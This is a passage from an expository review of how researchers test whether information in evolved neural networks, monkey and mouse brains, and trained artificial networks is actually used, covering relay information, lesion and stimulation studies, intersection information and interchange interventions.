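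Schossau and colleagues tested the value of stored information more directly, by rewarding it during evolution. They multiplied each agent's ordinary fitness by 1 plus its R divided by the maximum R. Over 128 runs, these agents improved faster at catching blocks and ended with higher average performance than agents selected for performance alone. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that information about the world can help evolution. But rewarding longer genomes or sparser wiring helped even more, so the benefit isn't specific to representation.

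### Features spread over several units

R can also be calculated for a single feature and a single unit:

Rᵢⱼ = I(Eᵢ;Mⱼ|S)

Here Eᵢ is a feature, such as the block's direction, and Mⱼ is one unit. Hintze and colleagues put these values in a table with a row for each feature and a column for each hidden unit. They expect that a person designing a network by hand would probably reserve a unit for each feature, which would leave most of the table empty. In the evolved networks, units often held information about several features, and several units held information about the same feature.

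They call this overlap smearedness. Suppose that a unit holds 0.2 bits about the block's direction, 0.5 bits about its location and 0.3 bits about its size. For each pair of features, we take the smaller value and add up the results:

min(0.2, 0.5) + min(0.2, 0.3) + min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7

A unit with information about only one feature scores 0. The network's smearedness is the sum of all its units' scores. A second version compares pairs of units for each feature to measure how far that feature is spread over the network.

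A network can score as more smeared just because it holds more information. If the unit in the example held twice as much information about every feature, its score would double to 1.4, although the proportions would be the same. The second version of the score also can't distinguish copies from complementary shares. Suppose units A, B and C each carry 1 bit about the position of the dot on the screen, and C is a copy of A. A and B score 1 as a pair, and so do A and C, but only the first pair gives the full position.

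Some stored information doesn't appear in the table. Bohm and colleagues also evolved Markov brains to repeat a series of binary digits after various delays. In one network that did this perfectly, one unit held the current digit and another recorded whether that digit differed from the previous one. The two units together were enough to recover the previous digit, but neither carried any information about it alone, so both entries for that digit in a table would be zero. Bohm and colleagues therefore search for the smallest group of units that carries the information, and call the size of that group the information's fragmentation, which is 2 in this case. The drawback is that the number of possible groups doubles with every additional unit.

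Hintze and colleagues compared smearedness in three kinds of network on a slightly different block-catching task, with 400 runs of each. One kind was the LSTM, a recurrent network with extra components that control what it stores.

| | Runs with perfect play | Smearedness | Robustness to sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov brains | 154 | lowest | highest |
| LSTMs | 64 | middle | middle |
| Simple recurrent networks | 130 | highest | lowest |

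To test robustness, they replaced some of the perfect players' sensor readings with random ones. They conclude that smeared representations make networks vulnerable to noise. The evidence is thin, because they fit a line to only three points, the averages for the three kinds of network. These kinds also differ in more than smearedness. In the simple recurrent networks, a wrong reading can affect every hidden unit at the next step, but in a Markov brain it reaches only the units whose gates read that sensor. The dense wiring might therefore cause both the smearing and the vulnerability.

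### Following information from input to output

R measures what a network holds about its world, but not whether that information reaches the output. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, define a measure for this, called relay information. They divide a hidden layer into a set of units of interest, Y_R, and the remaining units, Y₀:

I_R = I(X_in;X_out;Y_R|Y₀)

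In their experiments, X_in is the correct label of an image and X_out is the network's answer. The three-way term is the information that the label and the answer share, minus whatever they would still share if we knew Y_R. All the information about the label has to pass through the hidden layer, so the label and the answer share nothing more once we know every hidden unit. The formula then reduces to:

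I_R = I(X_in;X_out|Y₀)

The relay information of a set of units is therefore the information that the label and the answer still share when we know the state of all the other units. Suppose a network names the quarter of the screen that contains the dot, and its hidden layer consists of units A and B. The relay information of A is 1 bit. If we add a unit C that copies A, the relay information of A alone falls to 0, but A and C as a set have 1 bit.

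Hintze and Adami applied the measure to networks that used 20 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. Twenty units can form more than a million sets, and checking all of them took about 24 hours. They also tried a greedy search, which starts with all 20 units and repeatedly removes the one whose removal loses the least information. This requires only 210 calculations and took about 30 seconds. In the full enumeration, fewer than 0.9% of sets held at least as much information as the one the greedy search found.

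The search can go wrong when units carry the same information. If a group of three units duplicates a group of two, removing any one of the five initially loses no information, so the search may break up the smaller group and keep the larger one. The search can also go wrong without redundancy. Hintze and Adami offer a proof that it is safe in that case, but the proof considers the total information in the remaining units. It shows only that removing a group never loses less information than removing the best single unit to drop. Suppose that two units jointly hold 1 bit that neither holds alone, and a third holds 0.9 bits about something else. The search removes the third unit first, because that loses the least information. It then has to break up the pair, which leaves a single unit that carries no information. Keeping the third unit instead would have preserved 0.9 bits.

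To test the method on a network whose organisation they knew, Hintze and Adami trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units, to recognise one digit each. They then joined these into one network with 20 hidden units, without further training. The method correctly identified the pair of units for each digit. An ordinary network trained on all ten digits at once had no such clear groups. Information about each digit passed through many units, many of which were not essential on their own.

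### Checking the measure with knockouts

If a set of units has high relay information, the network's performance should depend on them. Hintze and Adami tested this with knockouts, disabling units and measuring the loss of performance. They disabled a unit by setting its activation to 0, which they consider closest to removing it. Holding the activation at 1 instead would change nothing if it was always 1 anyway, but could badly disturb the network if it was normally −1.

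Large sets of units tend to carry more information, and losing them tends to do more damage, so Hintze and Adami took set size into account. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the network built from ten parts and at least 45% in the ordinary network. It is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to which units matter. Hintze and Adami attribute the weaker relationship in the ordinary network to information being spread over many units. The way they measured information may also contribute, because they reduced each activation to two levels before the calculation, while the network used the exact values.

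Knockouts can mislead, so disagreement with an information measure doesn't always count against the measure. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial system of 24 components whose roles were known in advance, including three redundant pairs. Disabling one member of a pair had little effect, but disabling both removed the function. An experimenter who disabled components one at a time would conclude that neither was important. Testing every pair would reveal the mistake, but it would take 276 experiments instead of 24 and would still miss a function with three copies. The opposite mistake is also possible because, as Hintze and Adami point out, noise in a unit that carries no relevant information can still disturb the output.

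Fully recorded networks are useful for checking other measures in the same way. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* used Markov brains evolved to detect motion or locate sounds. It compared their circuits with the results of transfer entropy, which estimates the flow of information from one unit's past to another's future. It also used knockouts to find out how much each logic gate contributed to the task.

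Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023) combined relay information with smearedness in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 100 digit classifiers at each of several rates of dropout, the training method that switches off random units. For each network they made a table of how much information about each digit passed through each hidden unit, and calculated its smearedness. Dropout increased smearedness over a wide range of rates. Networks with lower smearedness were better at classifying images altered slightly to cause errors.

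This is stronger evidence than the comparison of three kinds of network, because all of these networks had the same architecture. Layer size matters because, as Sardar and colleagues acknowledge, smearedness depends on the size of the table. But the correlation pools networks trained with different amounts of dropout. High rates both increased smearedness and reduced resistance to the altered images, so dropout could produce the correlation even if smearing did no harm. Resistance to one kind of damage also doesn't imply resistance to another. Gutknecht and colleagues found that silencing random units during training made networks much more resistant to the loss of a unit, which is a different test from resistance to a misleading image.

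## Testing whether brains use the information

Hintze and Adami could test whether a unit mattered by disabling it and running their network again. Neuroscientists try the same test on living animals, although they can't reach every cell and the animal may adapt to the damage.

These experiments test for the property that Pohl and colleagues call functionality, the fourth of their dimensions after sensitivity, specificity and invariance. A response r is functional as a representation of a feature s if later processes that rely on information about s get that information from r. In their apple example, a response to ripeness is functional if the participant uses it to decide whether to eat an apple.

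The claim that the brain uses the information is causal. Suppose activity in the area the decision relies on spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in processing ripeness. If the neighbouring area copies the first exactly, it has the same sensitivity, specificity and invariance, and it predicts the participant's choices equally well, including the mistaken ones. But if experimenters could separately switch each area's response from "unripe" to "ripe", only the change in the first area would make the participant eat the apple. Better recordings can sometimes help distinguish the two areas, since a noisy copy would predict the choices less well than the original. But as Pohl and colleagues point out, no observational data can exclude a cause that nobody recorded.

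Pohl and colleagues also accept effects on other brain areas as evidence that the brain uses information. In one experiment, stimulating a monkey's frontal eye field, an area involved in directing the gaze, increased the information that part of the visual cortex carried about a stimulus.

### Moving dots and area MT

In the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex, more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same direction. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments on this area in which monkeys watched a patch of dots and reported the direction of motion by looking at one of two lights. Some of the dots moved together while the rest appeared at random places. The monkey's threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for it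 to answer correctly on 82% of trials.

In 1988, Newsome and Paré injected a toxin that destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT on one side of a monkey's brain. The next day, the monkey's motion thresholds were three to eight times as high in the opposite half of its visual field and unchanged in the other half. It could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes as well as before, so the damage had not just made it inattentive or blind. With daily practice, the monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey lost all of MT on one side and had a permanent deficit, though a smaller one than in the first week.

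These lesions show that MT contributes to judgements of motion, but not that the judgements use its signals about direction. MT might only supply general excitation that another area needs. Recordings showed that the signals were at least good enough to support the judgements. For 76% of 60 neurons, an ideal observer comparing the neuron's responses with those of an imaginary partner that preferred the opposite direction would have had a threshold within a factor of two of the monkey's.

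Salzman, Britten and Newsome then tried to change what the signals indicated. On a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current through an electrode at a site where the neurons preferred the same direction of motion. If the monkeys used these neurons to judge direction, the current should make them report that direction more often, whereas interference should only make them less accurate. The current had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it biased the monkeys towards the preferred direction. The effect was equivalent to making another 7.7% of the dots move that way in one example and another 20.1% in a second.

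The current probably affected the monkey's perception of motion, rather than only its eye movements. The preferred direction varied from site to site, and so did the eye movement needed to report it. Stimulation had little or no effect when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field to which the stimulated neurons did not respond. In one case, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, with opposite preferred directions, biased the monkey's answers in opposite directions. The experiment is good evidence about content as well as use, because the recordings predicted which way stimulating each site would change the monkey's answer.

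### Stimulating and silencing area LIP

The monkey also has to turn this evidence into a decision. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. While the monkey watches the dots, their firing gradually rises or falls, faster when the motion is stronger, as if they were adding up the evidence for looking there.

Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys that could answer as soon as they were ready. One of the two targets was at the location the stimulated neurons responded to. Stimulation made the monkeys choose that target slightly more often, as if another 2.1% of the dots had moved towards it for one monkey and 1.0% for the other. They also chose it faster and the opposite target more slowly. The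 current never triggered an eye movement by itself, and it did not change reaction times on trials with a single target and no decision to make.

Hanks and colleagues explain these effects with a model in which the brain adds up noisy samples of evidence until the total reaches an upper or lower limit:

new total = old total + k·C + noise

Here C is the strength of the motion, positive for one direction and negative for the other, and k sets how much each sample counts. Adding 0.5 to each of ten samples raises the total by 5, while adding 0.5 once to the total raises it by only 0.5. In a monkey stimulated in both areas, MT stimulation acted like an addition to each sample, while LIP stimulation acted like a fixed addition to the total, equal to about 17% of the distance to the limit. This would explain why stimulating LIP changes choices less, even though LIP is closer to the decision.

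The model separates the roles of MT and LIP, but it doesn't establish that LIP's total consists of evidence about motion. A monkey that preferred one target before the dots appeared would also start closer to one limit.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared recordings from both areas with the effects of muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. They measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed the same. This "choice probability" is how often we could use the firing to tell apart two trials with the same stimulus but different choices, where 0.5 is chance.

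| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion after silencing | 68.5% | 3.7%, not significant |
| Effect of stimulation on choice, as a percentage of moving dots | 11.1% | 1.6% |

The last row comes from Hanks and colleagues and compares sites where stimulation had similar effects on reaction time. LIP predicted choices much better than MT, yet silencing LIP had no measurable effect on the decisions. Neurons near the electrode fell silent, and the monkeys became about 9% less likely to pick targets on the affected side when they could choose freely, so the drug had worked. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's activity may result from feedback about a decision that other areas have made, which would make LIP like the spill-over area in the apple example. They add that electrical stimulation can activate connected areas, and Hanks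 and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out current travelling backwards along nerve fibres.

### Does LIP represent the evidence?

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced a volume of LIP about 1.5 times as large. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first, while the researchers tracked their choices trial by trial. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced side less often than before. This bias faded and had nearly disappeared after 500 trials, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next.

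Other neurons had evidently taken over, so normal performance after inactivation doesn't prove that the silenced area usually has no role. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections had left many of the relevant LIP neurons working. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation within and across sessions and found none. The earlier experiment also used a different display, which Jeurissen and colleagues suggest may have given the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time.

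It is therefore hard to maintain that LIP only reflects decisions made elsewhere. Silencing LIP may have disturbed other areas, but any such explanation would also have to account for the stimulation results. The decision does not depend on LIP alone either. LIP probably plays a partial role, in that other areas carry enough of the same information to replace it. Similarly, if units A and C both indicate which side a dot is on, and the network normally reads A, then the network uses A even if it can learn to read C.

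It is clearer that the brain uses LIP than what LIP represents. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere biased choices against one target but did not consistently reduce sensitivity to the evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues attribute the preserved sensitivity to LIP in the other hemisphere, which still carried evidence for and against both choices. However, reduced interest in targets on one side would also produce a bias, so the bias can be explained without reference to motion.

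LIP's role also seems to vary with the task, which would make its coverage partial. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* (2025) cites an inactivation experiment in which LIP contributed more to evaluating the stimulus than to selecting the action. *Anatomical circuits for flexible spatial mapping by single neurons* (2025) describes LIP neurons that respond to a stimulus in one place and to planned eye movements towards another. For such neurons, an experiment's result depends on where researchers put the dots and the targets. Katz and colleagues put a target, but not the dots, in the silenced part of the visual field.

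Newer tasks also separate parts of the decision that coincided in earlier tasks. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) reports recordings from 3,566 LIP neurons in monkeys that first looked at a neutral target to show that they had finished deciding, and only later reported the direction. This design can distinguish activity related to ending a decision from activity related to its content, but finding out which of them the monkey relies on would require an intervention.

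### Intersection information

Interventions are not always possible, so researchers have also looked for better ways to estimate use from recordings. A neuron may carry information about a stimulus and also information about the animal's choice, but these may not be the same information. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, define intersection information as the part of the stimulus information in a neural response that also informs the choice. They use partial information decomposition, with the definition of redundancy by Bertschinger and colleagues:

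intersection information = min[Red(C: S,R), Red(S: R,C)]

S is the stimulus, R the response and C the choice. The first term is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response share, and the second is the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share. Taking the smaller term ensures the result never exceeds the mutual information between any two of the three variables. The first term alone is not enough, because an independent stimulus and response can still share information about a choice that depends on both.

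Suppose an animal earns a reward for reporting which quarter of a screen contains a dot. One neuron fires early for dots on the left and late for dots on the right, with many pulses for dots in the upper half and few for dots in the lower half. The animal uses only the number of pulses, so it always gets the height right but guesses the side.

| | Timing of the pulses | Number of pulses |
|---|---|---|
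| Information about the stimulus | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about the choice | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Intersection information | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The timing carries exactly the information that the animal lacks. A researcher who measured only stimulus information would rate the two codes equally.

Pica and colleagues applied the measure to 299 neurons in the touch area of rats that distinguished textures with their whiskers. The rats chose correctly on about 77% of trials, and their mistakes helped separate the choice from the stimulus. Spike timing (when the pulses occurred) and spike rate carried similar amounts of information about the texture, 0.009 and 0.0085 bits per neuron. But the intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 for rate. By this measure, the rats used about 80% of the texture information in the timing and only about 30% of that in the rate. This is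 the opposite of the pattern in the example.

They also compared the auditory cortex and the posterior parietal cortex in mice that turned left or right to report where a sound came from. Neurons in the two areas did not differ significantly in how much information they carried about the sound's location. But intersection information was 24% of this amount in the auditory cortex and 73% in the parietal cortex, as one would expect if the parietal cortex were closer to the point where sensory information turns into a choice.

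These percentages can be large even when the brain does not use the information. Suppose that timing and rate both indicate the side of the dot, each is wrong on a random tenth of trials, independently of the other, and the animal follows only the rate. The timing still agrees with the choice on 82% of trials, because both usually match the stimulus. Its intersection information is about 0.32 bits, or 60% of the 0.53 bits it carries about the stimulus, although the animal uses none of it. We could detect this by comparing trials with the same stimulus, where errors in the timing would not predict the choice. But an exact copy of the rate in a spill-over area would pass that test even if the animal did not use it.

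Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a response that causes the choice from one that only correlates with the cause, and they recommend combining it with interventions. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) takes a related approach but uses choice probability instead of intersection information. The researchers measured how well slow electrical signals in MT and another visual area, V4, predicted monkeys' choices, then silenced the local neurons and measured again. The comparison is meant to separate the part of the signal that contributes to decisions from the part that doesn't.

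### Stimulating chosen cells

An electrode excites whatever is near its tip, so Newsome and colleagues did not know exactly which neurons their current reached. A train of 200 pulses a second is also unlikely to reproduce the activity that real motion causes. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, suggests that stimulating neurons while the animal sees a relevant picture, as in the MT experiment, may produce a more natural pattern. In another method, researchers make neurons sensitive to light and use a hologram to direct a laser at chosen cells while a microscope records others. With the system in *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026), 70% of the targeted cells in awake mice responded, and researchers could record thousands of other cells.

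*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) used this method to study illusory contours, the edges we seem to see between separate shapes that line up. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice responded to an illusory bar but not to the segments that produced it. Activating these neurons while the screen was blank made activity in the surrounding cortex resemble its response to a picture of the illusion, so other neurons do respond to these cells' signals. But the result does not show that the mice saw a bar. Hillel Adesnik, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the team could not say whether the activity reached the highest levels of perception.

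Experiments that do measure behaviour have given less clear results. In one, mice compared whisker movements on the two sides of the face and licked left or right to answer. Activating more neurons in the touch cortex biased their answers more, but most of this effect came from neurons that had not encoded the whisker movements. In another, mice had to detect visual stimuli, and activating the most visually sensitive neurons changed their behaviour no more than activating random ones. The best predictor of the change in behaviour was how much the stimulation affected the rest of the network.

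These results make a behavioural effect weaker evidence of a representation. If a mouse responds only to the total activity in an area, exciting almost any cells there may change its answer, whatever those cells normally respond to. The MT experiment is more convincing because stimulating sites with opposite preferences had opposite effects.

Choosing which cells to stimulate also doesn't give researchers complete control over them. Light aimed at one neuron can activate its neighbours. To reduce these unwanted responses, Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues (2025), in *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo*, measure how sensitive each neuron is to light aimed nearby, then calculate where to aim. The network may also react to the stimulation. *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* (2025) describes how activity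 among neurons tuned to similar sounds rebalances when researchers stimulate a few of them. To make the artificial pattern more natural, Bounds and colleagues (2023) adjusted the light for each cell until the group reproduced the firing rates that a visual stimulus had evoked. Matching the rates may still not be enough if, as the rat experiment suggests, later areas also use the timing of the pulses.

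## Swapping internal states in artificial networks

In the mouse experiments, Bounds and colleagues had to adjust the light for each cell to imitate activity that a picture had evoked. In an artificial network, we can copy activity exactly. We run the network on one input, record the activations of some units, and substitute them for the same units' activations while the network processes a second input. If the units represent a certain variable, the network should then behave as if that variable had its value from the first input and everything else came from the second. This operation is called an interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the basis of a method for testing hypotheses about networks.

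### A network that computes "and"

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to say whether two inputs, p and q, are both true. The hypothesis is a simple model with two intermediate variables: V₁ copies p, V₂ copies q, and the answer is true when both are true. The network receives 1 for true and 0 for false, and has two hidden units:

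H₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

H₂ = 0.05p + 0.50q

output = H₁ + H₂ − 1

An output above 0 counts as "true". The network gets all four inputs right:

| p, q | H₁ | H₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

H₁ depends mostly on p and H₂ mostly on q, so we align V₁ with H₁ and V₂ with H₂. One test of this alignment goes as follows:

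1. Choose a base input, such as (false, true), and a source input, such as (true, false).
2. In the simple model, run the base input but give V₁ its value from the source, which is true. V₂ is also true, so the model predicts "true".
3. In the network, run the base input but give H₁ its value from the source, 0.45. H₂ stays at 0.50, so the output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, or "false".
4. Compare the answers. They differ, so the swap fails.

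There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, which makes 32 swaps. The network passes 26 of them, or 81.25%. When p and q are both true, the output is above 0 only because each unit also receives 0.05 from the other input. In all six failures, the swap leaves out one or both of these contributions, so the output is 0 or −0.05.

The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network, under a given alignment, if every swap has the same result in both. This network behaves like the simple model on every input but fails at least one swap, so it does not have the simple model's internal structure. After one training update based on a failed swap, the network passes all 32 swaps, and its answers to the four ordinary inputs do not change.

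A swap disrupts the network less than silencing a unit because the new activation is one the unit takes on some input. But the resulting combination of activations may not occur on any input. No input produces an H₁ of 0.45 together with an H₂ of 0.50, so the test partly measures how the network behaves in a state it never reaches without intervention.

Swaps can also show that a state has no effect on the output, even when a probe reads it perfectly. The 2021 paper describes a network that adds three numbers using three hidden units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the total and the third holds the last number, but only the second influences the output. When the network is adding 1, 2 and 3, we can replace the first unit's activation with its value for 4, 5 and 6. If the network used this partial sum, it would output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, but it still outputs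 6.

Geiger and colleagues found a similar contrast in BERT, which they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes could decode the relation between corresponding noun phrases at nearly every location the researchers tested, but swapping internal states had the predicted effect at only a few.

### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report the proportion that succeed, the interchange intervention accuracy:

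accuracy = (swaps where the network and the simple model give the same answer) / (all swaps)

We need to know how easy the swaps were before we can interpret this number. A network that always answered "false" would pass 24 of the 32 swaps above, or 75%, which is not far below 81.25%. In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues therefore distinguished "impactful" swaps, which should change the answer according to the simple model. Only eight of the 32 swaps are impactful, and the network passes four of them.

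The score is also an average, which is only one way to measure how closely a simple model fits. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the worst case, which is the largest difference between what the simple model predicts and what the detailed system does across all allowed interventions and background conditions. The simple model is an approximate abstraction with error α if this difference is at most α, and an error of zero means an exact abstraction. If a wrong answer counts as a difference of 1, the "and" network has a worst-case error of 1 but an average error of 0.19.

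The worst case is the right standard for someone who needs a guarantee, but under it a single failure in a million swaps counts the same as constant failure. Beckers and colleagues also define a measure that averages over background conditions but still uses the worst intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a broader theory that covers approximate matches as well as exact ones. The theory also describes many other ways of testing networks, such as disabling units or steering their activations, in the same terms.

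### Looking for a variable in rotated coordinates

A failed swap may only mean that we looked for the variable in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a second network that computes "and":

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

These weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. The network answers all four inputs correctly but passes only 30 of the 32 swaps. For example, if the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), replacing H₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, although the simple model predicts "true". We can undo the rotation with two new coordinates:

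Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ = p

Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂ = q

If we swap Y₁ instead of H₁ and then convert back to activations, the output is 0.08, and the network passes all 32 swaps. Each variable was present in full but spread over both units.

Distributed alignment search learns the right rotation, which nobody could find by eye in a layer of several hundred units. The researcher chooses a layer, a simple model, and how many rotated directions to reserve for each variable. A program then adjusts the rotation step by step until swaps along those directions produce the answers that the simple model predicts. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

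The main experiment, from 2023, used a task that psychologists give to children and apes. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to perfect accuracy, then tested whether it worked out the relation within each pair before comparing the two relations. In the first hidden layer, the best rotation passed 100% of the swaps. Groups of neighbouring units passed at most 60%, and the individual units closest to the learned rotation passed 73%. By the third layer, every method scored close to 50%, about the same as guessing.

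These figures are the best of three runs and come from the data used to fit the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high. But the difference between 60% and 100% is large, and it supports Saha and colleagues' point, made with other tasks, that a network can have separate parts even when its units do not.

Swaps can succeed every time and still leave some doubt about what the swapped directions represent. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model that compared sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found directions that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, and swaps along them always succeeded. They then searched within these directions for the identity of the individual word, and could swap that separately with 97% to 98% success. The directions apparently held the two words, which together determine the relation between them. In the task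 with pairs of objects, the same check scored only about 50%, so that network does seem to have represented the relation itself.

The search can also find structure that did not come from training. In untrained networks that performed at chance, scores rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

### What a score of 80% means

Suppose that a search has found directions that pass about 80% of swaps. The network may hold the variable imprecisely, so that any swap can fail. It may hold the variable perfectly for some inputs and not at all for others. Or the directions may hold a different variable that often has the same effect. Each of these could happen with 100 inputs:

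| What happens | Score | Largest group in which all inputs can be swapped with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each swap fails at random 19% of the time | 81% | usually 13 or 14 inputs |
| Swaps work among 90 inputs and fail whenever they involve one of the other 10 | 81% | 90 inputs |
| Swaps always work within each of two groups of 50, and 60% of the time between them | 80% | 50 inputs, with a second group of 50 |

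The scores are nearly the same, but the groups are very different. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use this difference to diagnose imperfect alignments. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable in the simple model. A set of inputs is interchange-consistent if every pair in it is.

We can picture the inputs as points, with a line between each consistent pair. A consistent set is then a clique, a group of points that are all connected to each other. Geiger and colleagues had already looked for the largest clique in 2021, running a million swaps among 1,000 sentence pairs for each location in BERT. But a single failed swap excludes an input from a clique, which is too strict for a noisy network. Li and colleagues accept a group if at least 98% of its pairs are consistent.

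Their method is to keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, find a candidate alignment, sort the inputs into groups, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier works on new inputs, the boundary between the groups is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

### The wrong variable, and the right variable for some inputs

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the logical formula (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, in which each part was true half the time. They deliberately started with a crude hypothesis that had a single variable, the final answer. They then searched for a location that matched this variable and found one early in the network's processing where 78% of swaps passed.

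We can work out what to expect if this location actually held only o₃. Swapping in o₃ has the same effect as swapping in the final answer unless o₃ is false in the source and exactly one of the two inputs has o₁ and o₂ both true. The probability of that is:

0.5 × (2 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.1875

Units that held the wrong variable perfectly would therefore pass 81.25% of the swaps. The first "and" network got the same score, although its units held roughly the right variables with small impurities.

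Sorting the inputs into two groups revealed the mistake. In one, o₁ and o₂ were never both true, so the final answer always matched o₃, while in the other they were always both true. This suggested a missing variable, "o₁ and o₂", which Li and colleagues added to the simple model and then located in the network. They repeated the procedure on an earlier trace of that variable, which separated out o₁. They conclude that the network follows the formula as written instead of the logically equivalent (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

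Li and colleagues overstate this by describing it as recovering the hypothesis from scratch. They knew the formula, so they knew which properties to look for when they compared the groups. Someone who didn't know it would have to work out what separated the two lists of inputs. Li and colleagues do acknowledge that the method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis to begin with.

In the second experiment, the hypothesis covered only part of the model's behavior. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model, read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by using the relevant sentence's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of prompts were consistent with this hypothesis. The well-explained group contained mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last one, while the rest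 were mostly about the six in between.

Among prompts selected by a classifier that used only the position, 90% of swaps succeeded, compared with 98% for a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder. Earlier researchers had already found the weakness in the middle of the list by inspecting each position, but this method found it without anyone specifying where to look.

The third result is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that represented a city's main language separately from facts such as its country or time zone. Only 14.3% of swaps succeeded overall, but about 98% succeeded within each of two groups, one made up almost entirely of English-speaking cities and the other of Spanish-speaking cities. Li and colleagues say that the directions are highly faithful for these languages but do not capture language in general.

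Even the limited claim seems too strong. If both cities are English-speaking, swapping their language should change nothing, so the swap would succeed even if the directions had no connection with language. To show that the directions represent English, an experimenter would have to move them into a prompt about a Spanish-speaking city and get the answer "English". Such swaps mostly failed. The earlier requirement that swaps be impactful would have excluded these successes, and it would be sensible to apply it within every group. This objection applies less to the sentence-position experiment, because its well-explained group includes several different positions.

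### Several simple models for one network

Pîslar and colleagues, whose GPT-2 experiment on adding three numbers came up earlier, address partial coverage differently, by letting a hypothesis contain several simple models, each covering some of the inputs. For example, one could propose that a network starts by adding the first two numbers when the first number is small, but starts with the last two when the first number is larger.

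Researchers can always assign an input to a trivial model, which goes straight from the input to the answer. This model passes every swap test but does not explain how the network works. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a hypothesis as the proportion of inputs assigned to other models. They set a minimum score for swaps and assign as many inputs as they can to those models without going below it.

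They tested this on GPT-2 small, trained on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When they required every swap to succeed, single models covered half of the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, every model covered all the inputs, alone or in combination. A score of 80% was therefore compatible with many different accounts of the same layer and was no reason to prefer any of them.

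Combinations can fit more results simply because they have more parts, regardless of how the network works. Pîslar and colleagues also assigned the inputs after seeing which swaps succeeded, and they used every possible input, so they had none left for an independent test. A stronger hypothesis would include a rule for the assignment, such as "the first number is below 4", and predict the results of swaps not yet run. Li and colleagues' classifier is a step in this direction.

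### Information, use and misrepresentation

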